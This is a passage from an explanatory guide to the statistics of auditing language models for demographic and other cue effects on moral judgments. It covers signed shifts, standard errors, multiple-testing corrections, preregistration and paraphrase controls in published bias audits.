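Here Δᵢ is the log-odds of a verdict on dilemma i after the cue edit minus the log-odds after the control edit. The indicator dᵢ is +1 if the protagonist became a nurse and −1 if the protagonist became a car salesperson, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. Because dᵢ² is always 1, the least-squares estimate of β is the average of dᵢΔᵢ. If each swap is used in half the dilemmas, any shift common to both swaps cancels out, leaving the directional effect from the comparison of opposite cues, now on the log-odds scale.

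The coefficient β may still be close to zero when a cue affects judgments, for example if the model judges nurses more mildly for lying but more harshly for neglect. A cue can also have a clearly non-zero β but make almost no difference to verdicts, as Yang and colleagues found with gender in professional biographies.

| Measure | What the auditor needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | One verdict per version | Direction, and changes in confidence |
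| Signed shift | One verdict per version, or probabilities | Opposite shifts that cancel out |
| Log-odds shift | Repeated answers or probabilities | Opposite shifts, and how many verdicts change |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities, or many repeated answers | Direction, and how many verdicts change |
| Signed regression coefficient | A cue with two directions, and a score for each version | Opposite effects in different dilemmas |

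Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling noise, but it works only if the model writes its verdict first, so it doesn't suit models that reason before they answer. Developers of closed models such as Claude also don't provide the probabilities. In both cases, an auditor has to estimate them from repeated answers. The signed shift in percentage points is then the most practical main measure, because random errors in the estimates cancel out and readers can see at once how much blame has changed.

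### When nearly all the answers agree

Yang and colleagues simulated audits to find out how often each measure detects an effect of known size. They started with the actual log-odds of "yes" that two Llama models gave on three questions about each of 100 medical cases. To imitate a harmless edit, they added a random number to each case's log-odds. To imitate a cue edit, they added a new random number and an extra number that represented the cue. They varied the typical size of this extra number from 0 to 3 and ran 1,000 audits for each combination of settings.

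When the 8B model was asked whether the patient should visit a clinic, tests based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence almost always detected larger cue effects. Tests based on the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% false-alarm rate expected with no effect. The gap was widest for the question about lab tests, where the 8B model had answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases. There, two other measures that use only the final answers, mutual information and the phi coefficient, never detected a cue of any size, while the divergence still did.

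An answer flips only when its probability crosses 50%. A model that says "yes" with 99% probability has log-odds of 4.6. If a cue lowers the log-odds by 3, a very large shift, the probability of "yes" is still 83%. High confidence also makes the divergence less sensitive, and simulated effects on the 70B model's answers had to be larger before any measure detected them.

Part of the advantage comes from better data, though. The simulations calculated the divergence from exact probabilities but the flip rate from single sampled answers, which contain sampling noise. An auditor who can only sample answers would lose some of the benefit. The simulated cues also pushed the log-odds up as often as down, so the results don't show how well signed measures perform. If a cue shifts the log-odds in the same direction for most dilemmas, a signed measure of the probabilities may detect it more easily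 than the divergence.

### The standard error of the excess effect

In the invented audit, the nurse edit had an excess effect of 7 points. To see whether chance could have produced that, the auditor needs its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two edits of the same dilemmas:

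**standard error = √[(cue variance + control variance − 2 × covariance) / n]**

Each dilemma's shift is +1 if the verdict flips to "not wrong", −1 if it flips to "wrong" and 0 otherwise. The average of the squared shifts is therefore the flip rate, and the variance of the shifts is the flip rate minus the square of the average signed shift. For the nurse edit, this is 0.15 − 0.08² = 0.1436. For the paraphrase, it is 0.13 − 0.01² = 0.1299.

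If the two sets of shifts are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the standard error is √[(0.1436 + 0.1299) / 200] = 0.037, or 3.7 points. The excess is 1.9 times the standard error, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

Now suppose the auditor writes five paraphrases of each dilemma instead of one. Each has the same variance as before, and their average signed shift is again 1 point. If the five are independent, averaging divides the control variance by five:

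**√[(0.1436 + 0.1299 / 5) / 200] = 0.029**

The standard error falls to 2.9 points, the 95% interval for the excess runs from 1.3 to 12.7 points, and p is about 0.017. The estimate is still 7 points, but the auditor can now be more confident that the excess isn't zero. That p-value would not be low enough if the job were one of twelve cues in the audit. Adding more paraphrases would help little, because the cue edit alone would still contribute 2.7 points to the standard error.

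Real paraphrases are rarely independent. Some dilemmas are close calls that flip after almost any rewording, so their shifts tend to occur together. If the correlation between any two paraphrases is ρ, the variance of the average of m paraphrases is

**control variance × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m**

With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the excess is 3.3 points and p is about 0.04. If the correlation is perfect, the extra paraphrases add no precision and the standard error returns to 3.7 points.

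Correlation between the cue edit and the controls has the opposite effect, because it makes the covariance positive, which reduces the standard error. Both edits start from the same original verdict on each dilemma, so if both flip it, they flip it in the same direction. In the audit with one control, the standard error is largest if the nurse edit and the paraphrase never flip the same dilemma. The two edited versions then receive different verdicts in 56 dilemmas, with the nurse version getting the milder verdict in 35 and the harsher one in 21, and the standard error is again 3.7 points.

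At the other extreme, the flips overlap as much as possible, so the two versions differ in only 14 dilemmas, and the nurse gets the milder verdict in all of them. The excess is still 14/200 = 7 points, but its standard error is 1.8 points and p is below 0.001. The flip counts in the opening table fit both cases, so readers can't calculate the standard error from those counts alone. Auditors should therefore publish the verdict on every version of every dilemma.

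Comparing the two edited versions directly also shows that the original verdict drops out of the signed excess:

**(cue − original) − (control − original) = cue − control**

Repeating the original prompt therefore doesn't make this estimate more precise. The auditor still needs the original to calculate flip rates and to measure how much the control edit itself shifts the verdicts.

### Testing the difference

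Only a direct comparison of the two edits tests whether the job moved verdicts more than the rewording did, and it gave p = 0.06. Testing each edit separately on the same data can mislead an auditor. The nurse edit moved verdicts by 8 points (standard error 2.7, p = 0.003), and the paraphrase moved them by 1 point (standard error 2.5, p = 0.70). The auditor might report that the job has a significant effect and rewording does not, and conclude that the model responds to the job.

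Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this error very common and insist on comparing the two effects in a single test. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains that even large differences between p-values can mean little. An effect with p = 0.005 is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and one with p = 0.2 is 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the gap of 1.5 standard errors is only about one standard error of the difference.

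It is also a mistake to infer that two effects are the same because both are significant, since the cue's effect may still be much larger than the other edit's or point the other way. Yang and colleagues come close to this mistake in their replication of Q-Pain, a test of racial and gender bias in pain treatment. Five of 28 comparisons between patient groups were significant, and for four of the five a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. They conclude that this casts doubt on race as the cause. The doubt is reasonable, but they did not test whether the two effects differed in these five comparisons.

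In most of their other analyses, they did test the difference. For the divergence, they subtracted each case's value after the paraphrase from its value after the cue edit. They then tested whether the average difference was above zero with a paired t-test, which compares that average with its standard error. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only cue edits that move answers more than paraphrases do. A one-sided test is legitimate if the auditor chooses it in advance, but it halves the p-value when the result goes the expected way. For the 70B model on MedQA, the published p-value of 0.038 for the flip rate would be roughly 0.08 in a two-sided test.

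Pairing usually makes an audit more sensitive because dilemmas differ so much. In one comparison by Wang, a paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question. When he reduced the noise by averaging each question's answers over five successive stages of training, it was 3.5 standard errors from zero.

### What counts as one observation

Yang and colleagues resampled the MedQA questions, a method called the bootstrap. In the invented audit, a program would resample the 200 dilemmas in the same way, recalculate the excess effect for each resample, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The program has to keep each dilemma's original, cue-edited and control versions together, because drawing them separately would destroy the pairing and usually overstate the uncertainty.

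Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages such as the signed shift, because the standard formula works well with many questions. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as mutual information. Either way, the auditor must decide what counts as one independent observation. Five wordings of each of 200 dilemmas give 1,000 comparisons, but a dilemma that is a close call in one wording is probably a close call in the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and the software library *evalci* (2026) does the same for repeated answers to one question.

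Ignoring such groups can make the results look far more certain than they are. Miller recalculated standard errors for several tests whose questions come in groups. In DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An audit that puts many names or jobs into a few dozen stories also produces grouped questions.

A bootstrap over groups also needs enough groups. Blandfort and colleagues report that their cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 points in the task about which group to save, with an interval from 12.6 to 17.9. They resampled five demographic factors, such as age and wealth. Five factors allow only 126 different resamples, so the interval is less reliable than its decimals suggest. Even if it were twice as wide, it would still be well above zero.

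Mixed-effects models handle several kinds of grouping at once. An auditor could fit the following to all versions of all dilemmas:

**log-odds of "not wrong" = constant + γ × edited + β × cue + dilemma terms + wording term**

"Edited" is 1 for both the control and the cue version, and "cue" is 1 only for the cue version. The coefficient γ therefore measures the effect of editing at all, and β measures the additional effect of the cue. Each dilemma has its own starting level (a random intercept) and its own response to the cue (a random slope). The wording term lets each phrasing shift the log-odds slightly.

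Leaving out the random slopes means assuming that the cue has the same effect in every dilemma, which usually makes β look too precise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a basic model with intercepts only, but notes that slopes may be needed when the condition varies within items. In a cue audit, the condition always varies within items. Messing treats both items and prompt wordings as random draws because researchers want their results to hold for items and wordings they didn't test. He treats the language model as fixed because people choose particular ones on purpose.

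Mixed-effects models need more data than a paired test, and Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that they are easy to misuse. With only two or three wordings, the variation between wordings is almost impossible to estimate. When each dilemma has one cue and one control, the paired test on 200 differences is easier to check. A mixed-effects model becomes worthwhile when an audit has several wordings, judges or cues that overlap.

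### Brittleness with a direction

A signed shift might not need a control edit. If harmless rewordings push verdicts up as often as down, their effects should cancel over many dilemmas, leaving only the cue's effect. Some evidence supports this. The small edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva made to Reddit posts caused flips in all directions about equally often, and the invented paraphrase above shifted verdicts by only 1 point.

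But random flips cancel only if the same number of verdicts can flip each way. Suppose a model calls 180 of 200 protagonists "wrong", and an edit that contains no cue flips 10% of each kind of verdict. Then 18 verdicts become "not wrong" and 2 become "wrong", a signed shift of 8 percentage points. The nurse edit in the example produced the same shift.

Brittleness alone can also favour one verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that judge whether other texts are biased. Each item described two people and asked a question such as "Who lacked the stamina?" The judge model read a free-form reply and decided whether it supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 replies and had the models judge them again.

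| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither | Net shift towards taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 0.2 points |

On the clean replies, Llama chose "neither" in 55% of cases and one of the two people in 45%, so its imbalance can't come from a shortage of verdicts that could flip to "neither". The typing errors moved about 11% of its "neither" verdicts to one of the people, but only 0.1% of its other verdicts to "neither". Some verdicts also switched from one person to the other, which doesn't affect the net shift. Llama ran without random sampling, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole reply to reach a neutral verdict, but can take a side after taking in only a fragment.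 For GPT-5.4, the two directions did not differ by more than chance.

The 3,822 items combined only 42 different questions with 91 pairs of names, so they were not independent observations. Ryu and colleagues therefore counted the direction of the flips for each question, after also adding slang spellings and removing punctuation. Llama took a side more often than it abandoned one in 41 of the 42 questions, with one tie. For Qwen3, the count was 39 to 1. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual questions.

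It is less certain that the errors left the meaning intact, because no human checked the altered replies and misspelled names could have confused the judges. Ryu and colleagues also count any change of verdict from "neither" to one person as fabricated bias, without checking whether the new verdict matched a stereotype. But the result still matters for a signed measure, because edits without a cue produced a consistent shift.

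Other tests of LLM judges show the same problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the same model wrote both answers, yet irrelevant labels on them moved most judges mainly towards one answer. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation influence later judgments. On ambiguous items, a neutral history was associated with a shift of −0.161. Compared with that, a history full of "no" shifted judgments by a further −0.046, and one full of "yes" shifted them by +0.200. Without the neutral condition, the "no" history would seem to have a strong effect (−0.207) and the "yes" history hardly any (+0.039), but the "yes" history has the larger effect once the neutral shift is subtracted.

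Two further conditions in the study by Ryu and colleagues show why the control should be the same type of edit as the cue. In one, they added informal spellings and fillers such as "lol" to the replies. In the other, they replaced the fillers with particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar". The version with particles changed 12.0% of Llama's verdicts compared with clean text, which an auditor could easily mistake for a response to dialect, but the version with ordinary fillers changed 10.6%.

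## How can an audit of many cues avoid chance findings?

An auditor who tests twelve cues on five models in three prompt formats runs 180 tests. At the 5% level, a sound test flags a cue with no effect one time in twenty, so the auditor should expect nine "significant" results even if no cue matters. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the threshold. With one model and one format, the twelve tests would produce only 0.6 false positives on average, but if the tests were independent, 46% of such audits would still have at least one.

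Control edits don't prevent this, because every comparison still contains sampling error.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding anywhere in the family of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings:

**false discovery rate = average of (false findings / all findings)**

If an auditor holds the family-wise rate at 5%, at most five in 100 such audits will contain any false finding. The false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false, with the share counted as zero if there are no findings. At a false discovery rate of 5%, an auditor who reports twenty cues can expect one of them to be false.

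The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, and the list from a particular audit can contain a much larger share of false findings. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) limits this rate across all its tests of a model, but overstates the result by calling it a guarantee about the findings for that model. If no cue matters, every finding is false and the two rates are equal.

### Three corrections on twelve p-values

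Suppose twelve cues produce the p-values below. The fifth, 0.017, comes from the job swap in the example with 200 dilemmas. Without a correction, six of the twelve would be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
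| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

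The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p-value. With 12 tests, the threshold is 0.0042, and two cues meet it. Each test has at most a 0.42% chance of a false positive, and these chances add up to 5% over the 12 tests, so the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) can't exceed 5%.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here that is the third, 0.009, which is above 0.0050, so Holm also keeps two cues. Holm limits the family-wise rate just as Bonferroni does and never keeps fewer cues, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

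The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. Each p-value's threshold is its rank times 0.05/12. The auditor finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, then keeps that cue and all cues with smaller p-values. Here the procedure keeps five cues, because the fifth p-value, 0.017, is below its threshold of 0.0208 and no later value passes. A cue can be kept even if its p-value exceeds its own threshold. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0169, just above its threshold of 0.0167, that cue would still have been kept because the fifth passed.

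Many papers report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For M tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg version for the cue at rank i is the smallest value of

**p-value at rank j × M / j**

over all ranks j from i to M. For the job swap, this gives 0.017 × 12/5 = 0.041.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening audit, which selects cues for further study. A false finding at this stage leads to one unnecessary follow-up test, but a real cue that the audit misses may never be tested again. An auditor who publicly accuses a named model of judging car salespeople more harshly than nurses should instead limit the family-wise error rate with Holm's procedure, because readers will repeat that claim on its own and a mistake is hard to take back. The job swap would not pass Holm's procedure. Being among the five cues that Benjamini–Hochberg keeps does not make it 95% certain, because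 the 5% limit applies to the whole list and the weakest findings are the most likely to be false.

### What the corrections achieve in practice

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured this trade-off in data with known effects. They had language models rate the personality and mental health of invented Indian people. They then tested 738 subgroups, looking for pairs of identities, such as transgender and heterosexual, whose joint effect on the ratings differed from the sum of their separate effects. To compare methods, they built artificial datasets from the models' answers, removed all such interactions, and planted new ones of known size. Using a standard regression with Holm's procedure, they recovered 77.6% of the planted interactions, and 92% of the subgroups they flagged had one. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they recovered 89.3%, but only 64% of the flagged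 subgroups had a planted interaction.

The procedure was meant to allow 5% false findings, but 36% were false. Part of the gap probably arises because the correction covered tests of each trait in each subgroup, while the 36% is a share of subgroups. A subgroup with a real effect may be significant on several traits but counts only once, whereas false positives mostly fall in different subgroups. A cue audit has the same problem if it tests each cue in three formats and reports the cue whenever one format is significant. It's safer to combine the formats into a single test per cue before correcting.

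The regression's standard errors were also wrong, because they assumed equal noise in all subgroups. When Rahul and colleagues analysed the answers to individual questions in datasets with no planted effects, this regression flagged at least one subgroup in every dataset, despite a Bonferroni correction. With standard errors that let the noise differ between subgroups, it did so in 3.3% of datasets. A correction for many tests can't fix p-values that were too small to begin with, such as those from an audit that treats five wordings of one dilemma as five independent dilemmas.

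How much a correction for multiple testing changes an audit's conclusions depends on how strong the audit's evidence is. Blandfort and colleagues looked for conditions in which a model showed no clear preference without a cue, but cues shifted its choices more easily in one direction than the other. A condition was a combination such as a model, a pair of groups and a type of cue. They ran this test on their triage task about which group to save, a set of questions about social stereotypes called BBQ, and a set of everyday moral conflicts called DailyDilemmas. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to each benchmark.

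| Benchmark | Neutral conditions | Asymmetric at p < 0.05 | Asymmetric at p < 0.01 | Asymmetric after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 135 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| BBQ | 28 | 39.3% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| DailyDilemmas | 147 | 8.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

On triage, the correction removed only two of 60 findings, because 51 of them had p-values below 0.01. On BBQ, it removed three of eleven. On DailyDilemmas, it reduced the number of significant conditions from 13 to five. About seven would be expected by chance alone before the correction. The claim that apparently neutral models often lean one way under pressure is therefore well supported for triage but only weakly supported for DailyDilemmas.

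### Choosing the family

The smallest p-value in the example, 0.0003, is significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests but not for 180, where the threshold is 0.00028. An auditor could keep or lose this finding by changing which tests count as one family, so the auditor has to define the family before seeing the results. A reasonable rule is to include every comparison that the auditor would have reported as the same kind of finding. If the main finding could have been "one of these five models is biased by one of these cues", all 180 tests belong in one family. An auditor who will write a separate report on each model, whatever the results, can correct for each model's tests separately.

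*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, applies Holm's procedure separately to two families of tests. The first has 72 tests of whether countermeasures made models' outputs less violent, and the second has 96 tests of whether they made decisions less unequal. Separate corrections are defensible because the two families support different claims, but the chance of at least one false finding across the audit can then approach 10%.

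Correcting over much smaller families of tests is harder to justify. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used 720 tests to compare four models' answers to knowledge questions in 18 subjects under different personas, such as a man and a woman. Five differences were significant, and two remained after a Bonferroni correction. But the paper corrected only for the number of persona pairs within a group, such as the six pairs of four ethnicities. The comparison of the two sexes had only one pair, so it received no correction, although the paper repeated it for every model and subject. The finding of little bias is still credible, since a stricter correction could only have removed more differences.

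*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. It corrects its tests of individual words for multiple testing within each comparison, but not across its nine domains and its models and metrics, so it calls patterns across domains descriptive. For later studies, it recommends hierarchical control, in which an auditor first tests whole groups of hypotheses and then tests the individual hypotheses in the groups that pass.

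Comparing models adds tests too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so comparing every pair's sensitivity to each of twelve cues adds 120 tests.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, adding tests to a family can also make it easier for a cue to pass. Suppose the auditor adds twenty positive controls, such as asking whether Dana sells cars, all with p-values near zero. The cue with p = 0.04 then ranks 26th among 32 tests, so its threshold rises to 0.0406 and it passes. Positive controls therefore belong in a separate family.

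### When the tests are related

Tests in a cue audit are rarely independent, because they use the same model and dilemmas and often the same control edits. If the control paraphrases happen to make verdicts 5 points harsher, all twelve cues will look 5 points more lenient by comparison. If the cues share one paraphrase per dilemma and the cue edits are about as noisy as the paraphrases, the excess effects of any two cues have a correlation of about 0.5.

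Dependence between tests doesn't change the expected number of false findings, which is still nine in 180 tests. But the false findings come in clusters, so many audits will have few and some will have dozens. Several significant cues that share a control are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate under any dependence between tests, but they are stricter than necessary when tests are closely related. If all twelve tests were copies of one another, Bonferroni would hold the chance of a false finding at 0.42% instead of 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version valid under any dependence divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1, and would leave only two of the twelve cues significant.

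A permutation test can instead take the dependence from the data. Suppose each cue has its own matched paraphrase. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Divide each cue's excess effect by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each dilemma. On heads, swap the cue-edited verdict with the control verdict for all twelve cues at once.
3. Recalculate the twelve ratios and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
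4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. A cue's corrected p-value is the share of repeats in which the recorded ratio was at least as large as the cue's own.

Swapping all twelve pairs together keeps the correlations between cues. Recording only the largest ratio means that each cue has to beat the largest ratio that chance produced for any cue in the family. Rahul and colleagues used a similar rule for their 738 subgroups, with 2,000 reshuffled datasets. In tests without planted effects, it flagged something in 4.7% of datasets for individual questions, close to the intended 5%, but in 8.7% for trait scores.

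### Picking the most extreme cue

An auditor who looks at twelve results and tests only the most striking one still needs to correct for all twelve. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) corrected for this kind of selection in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*. They had models rate edited images and added cues that shouldn't affect the ratings. Four of the cues appeared in both benchmarks they used to compare the models' ratings with human ones. A red box around the edited area reduced agreement with people the most in seven of the ten combinations of five models and two benchmarks.

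If the worst cue in each combination were picked at random from the four, a cue named in advance would have a 0.35% chance of being the worst at least seven times. The chance that any of the four would do so is four times as high, 1.4%. Huang and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 0.0305 from a permutation test, but they don't explain how they shuffled the data, so it's unclear why their figure is higher. When they measured the average loss of agreement instead, the corrected p-value was 0.0001. The other three cues had a corrected p-value of 1 on both measures.

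Selecting cues by their results also exaggerates their effects. If the excess effects of twelve independent cues each have a standard error of 2.9 points and no cue has a real effect, the largest estimated shift towards leniency will still average 4.7 points. Real effects are exaggerated too. A cue with a true effect of 4 points is significant at the 5% level only if its estimate reaches 5.7 points. This happens in about 28% of audits, and the estimates in those audits average 7.5 points. A Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration worse by raising the threshold to 8.3 points, more than twice the true effect.

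Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration by moving each estimate towards the average of all the cues:

**pooled estimate = average + [V / (V + SE²)] × (estimate − average)**

Here, V is the variance of the true effects between cues, and SE is the standard error of the estimate. If the average effect is 1 point and the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate for the job swap shrinks from 7 points to 4.1. Pooling makes sense for cues of one kind, such as twelve job titles. If the family mixes jobs with loaded words and typing errors, the average means little, and pooling may hide a cue that really is exceptional. Twelve cues also give only a rough estimate of V.

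Pooled estimates can still produce false findings. Rahul and colleagues tested MAIHDA, a method from epidemiology that pools subgroups in this way. It flagged at least one subgroup in 29 of 30 datasets (96.7%) of artificial answers that were rounded to whole numbers and had no planted effects. Rounding itself creates some small interactions, but the researchers' own rule flagged something in only 20% of such datasets.

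### Choosing the prompt format after the results

An auditor who tries several prompt formats can easily run more tests than they count. Suppose they test a cue in three formats, report the one with the strongest effect and treat the others as trial runs. If the cue has no effect and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor will still find an effect 14% of the time. With twelve such cues, the chance of at least one false finding is 84%. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) uses the name PARKing for changing prompts until the results fit a hypothesis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommends that researchers run several models and prompts and report all the results.

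Preregistration means filing a public, dated plan before collecting data. For a cue audit, the plan should fix the cues, dilemmas, formats, control edits, main measure and family of tests. It must also specify how the auditor will handle refusals and other unusable answers, since excluding them afterwards can change the result.

Plans often need changes, and *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, shows how to handle them. It lists seventeen dated amendments and states whether any model data existed when each was made. For changes made after the researchers had seen data, it reports the verdict under both the old and new rules.

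*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) planned a family-wise correction for its main hypotheses but instead used Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. It argues that doing both would be redundant. That is debatable, because the largest of many Bayes factors is also a selected result. The main comparison would have missed significance either way, though, since its p-value was 0.086 and a correction could only have raised it. Readers can check this because the paper recorded the deviation.

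Preregistration protects less well when the data are answers from a public model, because researchers can test prompts until they find one that gives the result they want, then register the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers commit to running the final analysis on the first suitable model released after registration, since nobody can have tried it in advance.

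They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models had to identify AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, all presumed to be written by people. In the other, models judged which of two days of someone's diet had fewer calories, and the second day did about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 prompt configurations, 73.9% of the false effects in the first task and 72.7% in the second disappeared with the next model. In a preregistered trial, six of seven false effects disappeared in the same way.

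The diet result is probably weak evidence of differences between models. Thomas and colleagues counted an effect if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases. A fair coin would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so if the effects were due to chance, about 69% of them would disappear on a second attempt. They chose a low threshold on purpose, and the result still shows that chance findings rarely repeat. But testing the next model can't confirm an effect found in the current one, because the two may really differ. Confirming it requires new data from the current model.

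### Confirming one cue on fresh dilemmas

The simplest safeguard is a second audit with a single test. The auditor picks one cue from the screening, fixes the direction, measure and format, and runs the same model on dilemmas that weren't used to choose the cue. A single test needs no correction to the usual 0.05 threshold. Selection also doesn't exaggerate the new estimate, because the new data didn't influence the choice of cue.

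The second audit needs enough dilemmas to detect a real effect. With five paraphrases per dilemma, as in the job example, about 270 new dilemmas give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points. If the true effect is the pooled 4.1 points, the auditor needs about 790 dilemmas for the same chance. An auditor who plans for the exaggerated 7-point estimate will therefore often fail to confirm a real effect.

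When Rahul and colleagues repeated their audit of five models with 5,000 new personas, only 52% of the subgroups they had flagged were significant again. Some of the others were probably real effects that the new sample, half the size of the original, was too small to detect. The three most consistent findings reappeared in all five models when the researchers analysed answers to individual questions.

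A finding can depend on the prompt's wording, which testing on new dilemmas won't reveal. Under the main wording, 10 of 13 models attributed less anxiety to people described as both transgender and queer than the two labels' separate effects would predict. Only 5 of 12 models did so under one rewording, and 1 of 12 under another. The auditor should therefore choose several new wordings in advance and average the results across them in the single test.

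## What became of published demographic effects once a paraphrase control was added?

Yang and colleagues added matched paraphrases to three published audits that had found models responding to people's gender, race, age or way of speaking. In most comparisons, they could not show that the demographic edit moved answers more than a paraphrase did. They also tested a set of biographies in which they expected a gender bias, and found one. Many of their tests compared only the size of the shifts, so those tests could have missed a bias with a consistent direction.

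### Loans, visas and parole

DiscrimEval is the closest of these datasets to moral judgment. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios in which someone must decide, for example, whether to grant a person parole, a work visa or a mortgage. "Yes" is always the favourable answer. They varied the person's age, race and gender and measured how likely Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes". Claude was more likely to say "yes" for women, non-binary people and people of other races than for a white 60-year-old man, and less likely for people over 60.

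Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared the same reference man with 14 profiles that each differed from him in one attribute: two genders, four races and eight ages. For each scenario and profile, they also paraphrased the reference scenario, changing about as many tokens as the new profile did. The table shows six of the 14 profiles. A shift of +1.00 in log-odds would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%.

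| Profile | 8B: average shift | 8B: smallest p-value | 70B: average shift | 70B: smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.25 | 0.033 | +1.00 | 0.032 |
| Native American | +0.19 | 0.077 | +0.89 | 0.089 |
| Non-binary | +0.20 | 0.041 | +0.70 | 0.161 |
| Female | +0.21 | 0.010 | +0.33 | 0.048 |
| Aged 20 | −0.09 | 0.089 | +0.06 | 0.007 |
| Aged 100 | −0.16 | 0.144 | −0.72 | 0.044 |

The shifts on the 70B model resemble the original findings for Claude 2.0. The p-values come from comparing each profile with its paraphrases on five measures: flip rate, mutual information, the phi coefficient, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Kullback–Leibler divergence. No profile had a p-value below the Bonferroni threshold for 14 profiles (0.0036) on any measure, for either model.

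None of the five measures records whether "yes" became more or less likely. Suppose "Black" raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while the paraphrases raise them by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half. If the model initially gave "yes" and "no" equal probability, both edits produce the same average divergence. The tests would find no difference between them, even though the model consistently favours Black applicants and the paraphrases have no overall direction.

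In the published figures for the 70B model, the profiles with the smallest p-values are not always those with the largest average shifts. The 20-year-old profile had the smallest p-value but an average shift of almost zero, probably because it helped in some scenarios and hurt in others. The Native American profile had the second-largest average shift but a p-value of 0.089. Part of the mismatch may arise because a given shift in log-odds produces the most divergence in scenarios where the model was undecided. A rise of 1 in log-odds produces a divergence of 0.041 if "yes" started at 50%, but only about 0.001 if it started at 99%.

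Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are non-directional. They did not use their signed regression because each profile is compared with one fixed reference, not swapped in both directions. However, they had the log-odds for the profile and its paraphrase in each scenario, so they could have tested whether the average of the 70 signed differences was zero. They report neither that test nor the average shift after the paraphrases. Their finding that the demographic signal is indistinguishable from a paraphrase therefore applies only to its size, and it remains open whether Llama favours some of these groups.

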